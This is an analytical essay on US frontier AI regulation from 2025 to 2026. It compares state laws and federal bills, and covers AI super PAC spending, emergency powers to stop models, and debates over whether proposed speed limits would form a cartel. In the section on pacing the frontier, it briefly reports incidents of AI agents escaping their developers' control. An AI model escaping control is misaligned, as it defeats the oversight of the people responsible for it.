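| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same |
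| Safety framework | Must describe the company's approach | Must describe its measures in detail | Must describe the company's approach |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if the incident puts lives at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

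These fines are small for the companies that would pay them. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the threshold, and a lab with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. SB 1047 would have allowed much larger fines, as well as damages.

Anthropic supported SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI spoke in favour of the RAISE Act. It is hard to infer their motives from this support, because the laws place little burden on them. The California Legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily.

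The opponents of SB 53 listed in the committee's summary were trade groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it. The committee warned that some of these positions might predate the latest changes, from a week earlier.

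Legislators had dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 to reduce opposition. A year later, on 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two California bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, which OpenAI and Anthropic both backed. SB 813 requires a state agency to approve and oversee private organisations that assess the risks of AI systems, and to develop the criteria by 2028. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and requires them to be independent of the companies they assess. The arrangement resembles Ball's proposal for private inspection bodies.

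### How a revenue threshold protects startups

In 2024 a16z dismissed SB 1047's $100 million threshold because many AI startups had raised more than that. A revenue threshold avoids this objection because money from investors does not count as revenue. SB 1047 and New York's bill of June 2025 would both have applied in full to a startup that raised $2 billion, spent $300 million on computing power for a very large model, and earned $50 million in its first year. Under SB 53, the same startup has only the minor duties and faces no fine for neglecting the report.

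An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million. Legislators raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, which spared fast-growing companies that were still far smaller than the leading labs.

SB 53 combines the revenues of companies under common control. This could affect a fund that controlled several AI developers, but venture funds usually hold minority stakes, so their portfolio companies' revenues would not normally be combined.

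The law also addresses the complaint that a startup could become a regulated developer by modifying someone else's model. Its computing threshold includes fine-tuning, but a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, that much computing power itself. A startup that adapts a downloaded model with a little extra training therefore has no duties under the law, however much computing power the original developer used.

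The investors' best argument against SB 1047, that it would reduce the supply of open-weight models, is much weaker against SB 53, which has no shutdown requirement and does not make developers responsible for copies that other people modify. The framework SB 53 requires has to explain how a company protects unreleased weights, so the law does not treat publishing weights as a security failure. An open-weight developer would have to report incidents it discovered, but the law does not require it to monitor everyone who downloads the model. New York's June bill contained a ban that could have been a serious obstacle to open releases, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with Hochul.

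Investors could still worry that the laws will expand. The California Legislature wrote that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation might then be necessary. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. It cannot change them itself, whereas an earlier draft would have let the attorney general change who had to comply. A company that expects to stay below $500 million would therefore have plenty of warning before the law expanded to cover it.

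### What investors still objected to

Andreessen Horowitz opposed the RAISE Act in autumn 2025, when the bill still used the $100 million computing test, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. The firm's objection then could still have been about startups with a lot of investment and little revenue. Transformer also found that one industry campaign group had put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in New York that year.

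a16z's legal commentary concentrates on whether states should regulate AI models at all. *The Dormant Commerce Clause Explained* discusses how that constitutional doctrine might apply to SB 53, the RAISE Act and Colorado's AI Act, which governs AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states, and courts have inferred from this that states may not unduly burden that trade, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. A state law is vulnerable if it controls business in other states, or if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits.

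The first ground looks weak against SB 53. a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* concedes that a 2023 Supreme Court ruling narrowed the doctrine. The ruling let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the farms were in other states. Frazier, who argued for national authority on constitutional grounds in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, cited scholarship that records doubts about the rule against states controlling out-of-state business.

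The second ground depends on evidence about costs and benefits. a16z's *The Evidence Gap* argues that judges need better evidence and better tools for weighing it, and reports that Elon Musk's xAI had sued Colorado partly on this ground. The argument may work well against an expensive law with little benefit. It is harder to use against SB 53, because the largest developers were already doing much of what the law requires. a16z does not claim that the doctrine blocks every state AI law.

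a16z's *Who Regulates AI* argues that governments should regulate how people use AI, because regulating the technology itself reshapes the national market. This would be a strange preference for a fund that cared only about its startups, since rules on use would reach many startups that SB 53 exempts. It makes more financial sense for a fund that backs model developers, or for one that expects "regulating use" to mean little more than enforcing existing laws.

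Other venture investors shared the concern about state laws. In *Why Congress Should Protect AI Startups*, Lonsdale supported a federal override because state legislatures had considered more than 1,000 AI bills in a year. He blamed many of the bills on European rules that he said had "all but killed the sector in Europe". Most bills never become law, but startups have to follow the ones that do, and many of those have no $500 million threshold.

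This probably explains much of the continued opposition. A federal law that overrode all state AI laws would free startups from rules on hiring tools, chatbots and other products, and would also remove frontier laws that hardly affect them. An investor could sincerely want the first result and accept the second. That would not justify calling SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act a serious burden on small companies.

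### One national rule or many state laws

Supporters of preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, want a national rule because developers sell the same model everywhere. If one large state adopts a strict law, companies may follow it across the country, though voters elsewhere have no say in it. If state laws differ, every company has to track all of them, which is harder for companies without in-house lawyers. Supporters also argue that the Constitution gave Congress authority over interstate trade to prevent this kind of conflict.

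Supporters of state authority reply that Congress had not acted. In his veto of SB 1047, Newsom wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially without federal legislation. States can also learn from one another. New York set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California did, and Illinois added audits.

Lawyers disagree about how seriously the frontier laws conflict. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois act as part of an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says that together they amount to a national standard in practice. The laws' texts support the second description. A lab can satisfy all three incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, and it can write one detailed framework for every state. But this also means that three state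 legislatures have in effect set policy for the whole country, which some supporters of preemption dislike.

Two of the laws also allow for a federal standard. California may let a company satisfy its incident-reporting duties by following equivalent federal rules. Illinois offers a similar option if the federal rules also require outside audits.

For small companies, the fragmentation argument is much stronger against laws on particular uses of AI. A startup that sells a hiring tool in twenty states could face twenty definitions of a fair test. A good national law would help that startup and still protect job applicants. A law that only cancelled the state rules would save the startup more money but remove that protection.

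Congress considered something close to the second option in 2025. The House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* notes the irony that courts might now use the Commerce Clause to strike down laws that Congress chose to leave alone.

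President Trump then tried to limit state laws without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. The department set up a task force in January. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depended on how judges ruled and how much states feared losing the money. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following year.

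### Two networks of super PACs

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favours light regulation and a single set of national rules, began work in August 2025. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave another $25 million, and the venture investor Ron Conway also donated. The network followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that raised a large sum, attacked candidates who wanted stricter rules, and supported friendly candidates in both parties.

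In 2023 Andreessen accused some AI executives of seeking a government-protected cartel. Two years later he and the president of the most prominent AI lab were financing the same campaign. Financial interests can explain the alliance, because light national rules would save money for both a startup investor and a large lab.

Brockman was not speaking for OpenAI when he donated, and the company took a different position on at least one law. In November 2025, Leading the Future announced it would campaign against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. OpenAI expressed support for the act the following month.

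The rival network, Public First, started a few months after Leading the Future and supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million himself, and that Anthropic stipulated that its own money could not pay for election campaigns. Anthropic's gift may still free other donors' money for elections by covering the group's other work.

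The state laws Anthropic supported exempt startups, so its support for regulation does not look like an attempt to shut them out. The laws apply to OpenAI, but Anthropic has the same duties and is not obviously better able to afford them. Anthropic might gain commercially from a reputation for safety, or its leaders may believe what they say about the risks. Both explanations could be true, and the donations are not evidence for one over the other.

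### Why the spending totals differ

After the election, NDTV Profit reported that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million, or $117 million together. Other counts, which cover different groups, periods and kinds of spending, are far lower. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) gives a figure for Leading the Future that is barely half of NDTV Profit's.

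| Amount | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $54 million | NDTV Profit | Leading the Future; the report does not explain the basis |
| More than $63 million | NDTV Profit | Public First, by the group's own numbers |
| $79 million | Stan | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats, from an independent tracker |
| $50.7 million | Sledge | Both networks' spending in primaries, from federal records |
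| $28.4 million | Hashim and Irwin | Leading the Future and its affiliates up to mid-October |
| About $10 million | Stan | Leading the Future's spending in the general election |

The larger totals probably include some spending that a count of federal races would exclude. For example, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on the race for governor of Florida, and Public First gave $3 million to a separate super PAC that supported Scott Wiener's campaign for Congress. The totals probably also include the cost of staff, offices and advertisements that do not mention a candidate.

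A rough calculation supports the $54 million figure. Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman together gave Leading the Future $75 million, and the network finished with just over $20 million, so it must have spent close to $55 million, or more once other donors' money is included. It evidently did not collect all of the $140 million in commitments it had announced.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

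The most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, perhaps because he counted only spending that the networks reported directly to the Federal Election Commission.

Bores, a prominent opponent of Leading the Future, lost to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future's side got the result it wanted despite spending less, but this does not show that its advertisements caused the defeat. Bores might have lost without them, and he might have lost by more without Public First. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so his win did not give Leading the Future an obvious ally.

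The network may have cared more about frightening other legislators than about who won the seat. If so, the early signs were poor, since the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 within weeks of the primary and California passed its auditing laws in September. Some legislators elsewhere may have quietly dropped bills, but that would be much harder to detect.

Leading the Future also lost some of its support because of the campaign. Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected strongly. Conway said through a spokesperson in October that he would not donate again. Hashim and Irwin found that the network had reported no new donations in the quarter that ended in September, when a political group would normally be raising as much as it could before the election. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

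### The November results

Soon after the vote on 3 November, NDTV Profit counted 41 winners (85%) among the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed. Two of the 48 races still had no declared winner. Public First's candidates had won 10 of 17 races (59%).

Those percentages mostly reflect which candidates each network chose. If a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who have an even chance, it should expect about 43 of the 48 to win even if its money has no effect. A group that backs 17 candidates with even chances should expect eight or nine winners. The actual results, 41 and 10, are close to these hypothetical ones. Measuring influence would require knowing how much the money changed each candidate's chances, which a count of winners does not show.

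Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. A few days before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the two networks' combined direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of their money had gone to primaries, which often decide who will hold a safe seat.

Cryptocurrency and AI donors look more successful when measured by races than by money. A tracker run by the writer Molly White combines the two groups' spending in the primaries for 88 seats (*Election results*). The donors got the result they wanted in 80 of them (91%), but only 72% of the money was spent on the winning side, because they spent heavily in a few contests that they lost.

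Leading the Future also failed in the competitive general-election race where it spent the most. It spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Stan gives a higher figure of $4.8 million for two super PACs linked to the network. Public First, by contrast, helped elect Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped create Colorado's AI law.

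Brad Carson, Public First's co-founder, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". This is too strong as a claim about what his group's money achieved. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, so candidates who favoured regulation had an advantage that did not depend on Public First.

Spending on safe seats may still buy access to politicians after an election. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate. A network that mainly wants to block or weaken laws needs fewer allies than one that wants to pass them. But some candidates Leading the Future has backed seem to be unreliable allies. It spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Byron Donalds, whom it helped in the Florida governor's race, came out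 in favour of state AI regulation.

The main division in these elections was between people at competing labs. OpenAI's president funded one network and Anthropic's chief executive gave to the other, although both companies had supported the RAISE Act and would have to obey it. The investors behind Leading the Future were on the winning side against Bores and the losing side with Graham. Conway, who had invested in the same political project as Andreessen and Horowitz, abandoned it before the votes were counted.

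## The federal frontier AI bills of 2026

The Congress elected in November 2026 will have several proposals for a national law on frontier AI to consider. Anthropic published a framework in June and was showing lawmakers a draft bill by October. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan was rewriting it in November. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published five principles for legislation, two of which would limit how fast labs improve their models.

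The state laws cost the large labs little and did not affect the competition between them. A limit on progress could protect the leading lab's position or let its rivals catch up, and either would probably affect its profits far more than the price of an audit. Some critics say Anthropic wants a cartel, while others say it wants rules too weak to hold it back.

### From transparency to a speed limit

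In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei (2026) explained that Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws until then because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take. Detailed rules might have burdened developers and missed the real dangers. He thought this had changed with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how serious a threat AI could be to computer security. He now wanted frontier models to have to pass technical tests, as aircraft do, with a power to block or reverse the release of models that failed. This is close to the licence Altman proposed in 2023.

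Anthropic published its more detailed Advanced AI Framework with the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days.

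In September, after incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked labs to let in independent evaluators, and asked democratic governments and the industry to manage the pace of AI together. He also wanted the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. President Trump rejected a slowdown.

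*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out the five principles. Three would require labs to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, who work inside the company. The other two are a speed limit that would rule out full recursive self-improvement and a limit on the pace of frontier AI in general. Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build better AI, and it is "full" when a model builds its successor with no human involvement.

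The speed limit would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Under the fifth principle, companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Amodei still opposed a pause, partly because he feared authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

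| | Anthropic's framework (June) and draft bill (October) | FRONTIER Act (July) and its reworking (November) | Amodei's principles (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁵ operations, from companies with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for two higher tiers of company | Leading AI companies |
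| Power to block a model | June: a government agency. October: a federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request, if a catastrophe is imminent | The Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent, with court review afterwards | The government, if the risk is unacceptable, including during training |
| Evaluators | Independent; registered with the Commerce Department; labs may pay them | Auditors for large developers; licensed verifiers as well for the largest | Government agencies or licensed organisations, and evaluators inside the labs |
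| State laws | October draft overrides some | July: overrides state rules on the same subjects. November: keeps stricter state rules | States mostly free to go further |
| Limits on pace | No general limit | November: disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement | Waiting period and safety thresholds |

### Which companies the bills would cover

An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan set a revenue threshold of $500 million a year. Hendrix wrote that the draft would cover firms including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, three of which had grown on venture money (*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act replaced this threshold with three tiers. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the bill covered only a "handful of companies" and not startups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan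 bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places some duties on every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its revenue. The developer must publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

A "large" developer is one that has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and register with the government. A "very large" developer is one that has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier.

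Because the amounts cover three years, a startup could count as a large developer if it spent about $333 million and took in $17 million each year. Anthropic's framework uses much higher yearly amounts, but a company has to meet only one of them. The table below applies both tests to four invented companies whose yearly figures stay the same for three years.

| Invented company | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
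|---|---|---|
| Startup with $20 million in revenue and $400 million in development spending; trains above 10²⁶ operations | Exempt | Large developer |
| Research lab with no sales and $1.2 billion in research spending; trains above 10²⁶ operations | Covered | Lowest tier only |
| Software company with $600 million in AI revenue; trains its own model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Covered | Exempt |
| Leading lab with $40 billion in revenue and $20 billion in development spending; trains above 10²⁶ operations | Covered | Very large developer |

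The startup in the first row is the kind of challenger a venture fund might back, and Anthropic's framework would not apply to it. If Anthropic had wanted to burden such companies, it could have proposed the thresholds that Obernolte and Trahan chose. The software company gives more reason to suspect Anthropic's motives, because a company that trains its own model may stop buying access to Anthropic's. But a compliance cost of $20 million a year would be only about 3% of the software company's revenue, which would hardly stop it from training a model.

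The same $20 million would equal all of the startup's revenue. Spending is a better measure for a company funded by investors, and $20 million would be 5% of the startup's spending, compared with 0.1% of the leading lab's. The real gap would probably be smaller, since the startup would pay for a yearly audit but not for the verifier.

Franklin's assurance is weakest on fines. The bill allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day in every tier. A startup that neglected its model report for 30 days could owe up to $30 million, whereas California's SB 53 does not fine developers of that size.

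The official who would administer the Act could raise its thresholds but not lower them, which gives investors some reassurance. Anthropic wants the thresholds reviewed every year and eventually based on capabilities instead of computing power, because dangerous models will probably need less computing power over time. That makes sense for safety, but a fund would be less certain which of its companies the Act would cover.

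The Act does not forbid open-weight models or require developers to monitor the people who download them. Publishing a model's weights can count as a substantial modification, which requires the developer to publish a new report. By default, an emergency order against a model would also apply to modified versions of it, so an order against one developer's model could affect a startup that had built on its weights.

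### Who could stop a model

In June Amodei wanted a government agency to be able to block unsafe models, but the draft bill that Anthropic showed lawmakers was much narrower. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relaying a Politico report, says the government could act only on a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

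The FRONTIER Act uses similar figures but lets the Commerce Secretary issue orders without asking a judge first. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed only with a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Defying an order can cost up to $10 million a day per violation.

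Under the Act, a lab would have to stop first and argue afterwards, while under Anthropic's draft the model would keep running until a judge decided. A lab interested only in profit would prefer the draft, but if the danger were real, everyone else would have reason to prefer the Act. Even under the Act, the government may intervene too late. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the Act's system of verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

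Anthropic's draft would also have barred every other federal agency from suspending a model, and the company had a recent reason to want this. In June the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA reports. The Trump administration had already banned it from the Pentagon in February. If a lab takes in $40 billion a year, half of it from its most advanced models, suspending those models for that long would cost it about $1.1 billion in sales, 55 times the $20 million a year assumed above for compliance.

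The suspension suggests that established companies don't always gain from state power over releases. The airlines in Stigler's example had a regulator that protected them, but a lab may face an administration that dislikes it, and the most advanced models are the most likely targets. The FRONTIER Act also offers labs some protection here by making the Secretary's order the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe, although they might still act on other grounds, such as export controls.

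Six weeks after the draft became public, Amodei proposed giving the government a much broader power. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that summarises his principles, the government could block a model's training and internal use as well as its release, provided the risk was unacceptable and the government followed a defined procedure. The first administration to hold this power might be the one that had suspended Anthropic's models. Financial interest alone does not easily explain why a company would ask for this, unless it expected the proposal to fail.

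### Who would check the labs

Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor checks whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. For very large developers, a verifier also judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. The verifier must report at least every six months, to the government and the company at the same time. It can lose its licence if a model it assessed turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended a remedy that the company failed to carry out.

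"Good enough" means a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer whose model has hundreds of millions of users can claim larger benefits than a rival with few users, so this test might allow the market leader to take more risk than its competitors. The bill leaves verifiers to work out how to compare benefits with risk.

Daniel King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, considers the Act the most promising proposal so far because it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. The verifiers' methods could then improve without a new act of Congress. Some in the industry disliked the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June version, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

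Both bills let the lab pay the people who check it. Anthropic's draft forbids payments that depend on the result, as the FRONTIER Act does for its yearly audits. That helps, but a lab can still hire someone more lenient next time. The threat of losing a licence gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but the FRONTIER Act makes them immune from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct. Ball's scheme instead gave legal protection to certified developers.

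Hot Air makes a more personal accusation, that Anthropic, its investors, its founders, their relatives or the effective altruism movement directly control all the institutions that would evaluate the labs. It mainly describes funding and personal ties, which fall well short of control. Still, few people can test frontier models, and many of them know one another. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry, and Congress's auditors would report each year on whether they are. These rules would detect financial ties more easily than shared beliefs.

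Since mid-October, Anthropic has given six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access to new Claude models similar to that of its employees, according to the Italian site Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI blogger thezvi praises the commitment but says the labs are not giving the full access they promised, because they also have trade secrets to protect.

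### Whether states could go further

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers to be transparent about catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Rep. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the Act's targets. States could still have regulated how people use AI, so companies that develop frontier models would have gained far more from this preemption than startups that sell hiring tools.

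On 19 November Trahan announced a change to "floor preemption", under which state laws stricter than the federal one would stay in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA, a tech trade group, had estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depended on CCIA's own assumptions about how much adoption would speed up.

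Anthropic's position is harder to follow. In June it said that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law. Its October draft would override state laws on risk disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, which fits the June statement only if the draft counts as a strong law. In a November essay quoted by thezvi, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should primarily be "a floor rather than a ceiling".

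Uniform rules are cheaper for a lab, so the October version fits Anthropic's financial interest better. The November version may reflect a change of mind, or the election held between the two versions. The Democrats won both houses and were unlikely to cancel the state laws, many of which their own state legislators had passed.

### What a speed limit would do to the leader

Suppose two labs each take four months to build a new generation of models, and the leader is two months, or half a generation, ahead. Each lab needs its newest model to build the next one. If the law makes both labs wait two months before using a new model this way, each generation takes six months. The leader is still two months ahead, but that is now only a third of a generation.

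A waiting period that applied to everyone would therefore preserve the labs' ranking but narrow the gap in capability. It would also stop the leader from using its better model to speed up its research and pull further ahead. A leading lab that expected to pull ahead this way would lose more from the waiting period than its rivals would.

The wording could change the result. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, but only for models that advance the frontier, and it exempts safety research. If a law's wait also applied only to models that advance the frontier, a lab that just matched the leader would not have to wait. In the example, the leader would finish its next generation after six months. The follower, two months behind but needing only four months, would finish at the same time.

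The fifth principle could also erase the leading lab's advantage. If no lab may pass a certain level of capability until it meets a safety standard, the leader reaches that level first and has to stop while the others catch up. It would regain its lead if it met the standard before they did, and Anthropic, which has invested heavily in safety, may expect to. Anthropic therefore has a commercial interest in how regulators write the standard, even if it sincerely wants a safety standard.

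None of these limits would apply in China. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A two-month wait per generation would use up six months of that lead over three generations, unless something slowed Chinese developers too. Amodei wants to restrict their access to advanced chips and supports three bills to do so. An investor who opposes any slowdown because of China has a stronger case against the waiting period than against audits, but needs to explain why chip controls would not offset the delay.

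### The cartel objection

Andreessen's cartel accusation in 2023 was about shutting out startups and open-source developers. The waiting period invites a stronger accusation, that it would let labs slow down together even if it shut no one out. Labs spend enormous sums on new models because each one loses most of its value when a better one appears. They would all save money by slowing down together, but none can trust the others to do it, and an agreement to slow down might break competition law. A waiting period set by statute would make the slowdown legal and punish any lab that didn't comply.

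The gain could be large. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month after running costs for six months, until its successor replaces it. Its profit is $3 billion, or $500 million a month. If a law stretched the cycle to eight months and prices held, the profit would be $5 billion, and the monthly profit would rise 25% to $625 million. Customers would pay the same price for models that improved more slowly.

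Some of the facts fit. The heads of competing labs endorsed the first essay, and Alberto says two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so many more shareholders now depend on its profits.

Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the Y Combinator-backed AI video startup Argil, made the familiar argument that rules for labs with large legal teams would let those labs write the rules and shut out newcomers, Freedom Bunker reports. He also complained that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI without addressing how to control the officials who could switch it off. China's Global Times, which has a national interest in the matter, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies" for the United States.

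The suspension in June supports Le Pogam's point about officials, but also makes it harder to believe that the labs would control the regulator.

A cartel works badly when outsiders can supply the same product. Chinese developers and smaller companies below the thresholds would not have to slow down. Ball's estimate of falling costs implies that matching a given model becomes about a third cheaper every two months. The extra two months in the example would therefore give competitors time to undercut the lab, which could eliminate some or all of the additional profit.

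Anthropic also slowed down before its rivals had agreed to anything, whereas a company counting on a cartel would normally wait for the others to commit. It delayed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

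These sacrifices are real but limited. Fourteen days is much less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, and a reputation for caution may win customers and political allies. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news article, reports that the company's shares rose 5% on the day of the essay. The rise may have had other causes, especially in the second week of trading, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

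Amodei's position on liability is better evidence against a purely financial motive. He wrote that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A profit-seeking lab would have asked for protection in return for accepting audits, a trade Ball had already proposed.

### Critics who thought Anthropic asked for too little

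Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's October draft "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other labs had. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. It was clearly weaker on the power to stop a model, because it added a judge and removed every other agency.

Others thought the November principles were also inadequate. Common Dreams reports that AI safety experts expected that they would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar, whose bill with Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligent AI, responded that AI too powerful for humans to control should be illegal. thezvi supports most of the principles but doubts that they would constrain labs in practice, because a lab could satisfy a duty to assess risks with a document written for the regulator. He says Anthropic already wrote one framework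 for SB 53 while keeping another as its real policy.

These critics suspect a different financial motive. In their view, a lab whose value depends on building more powerful models will propose rules that let it keep building them, and will describe those rules as restraint. Amodei's rejection of a pause fits this suspicion, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Thezvi points out that Amodei does not explain how he would find out whether AI can be built safely.

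The two accusations are hard to reconcile, because a waiting period too weak to slow Anthropic would also be too weak to stop its rivals from overtaking it. Both could be true of a law that only required expensive paperwork, which would burden the smallest covered companies most while the leaders carried on as before. Audits without consequences could produce that result, so startup investors and safety advocates both have reason to care how strict the audits are.

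### OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the prospects in Congress

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national AI safety rules, Reuters reported. In 2025 it had preferred a voluntary partnership. The change was not necessarily a return to supporting licensing, since mandatory rules need not require advance approval. A lab that expects regulation anyway has a financial reason to help design it, but that summer's incidents had also given OpenAI new evidence of danger. Common Dreams judged Amodei's later proposal more detailed and explicit than those from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

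Three weeks later OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported, but it is voluntary. Amodei welcomed it as a step towards embedded evaluators. A voluntary accord is the least burdensome kind of rule for a lab, because it can satisfy public demand for action and a company that breaks it pays no fine. A lab that signs it may also want a law.

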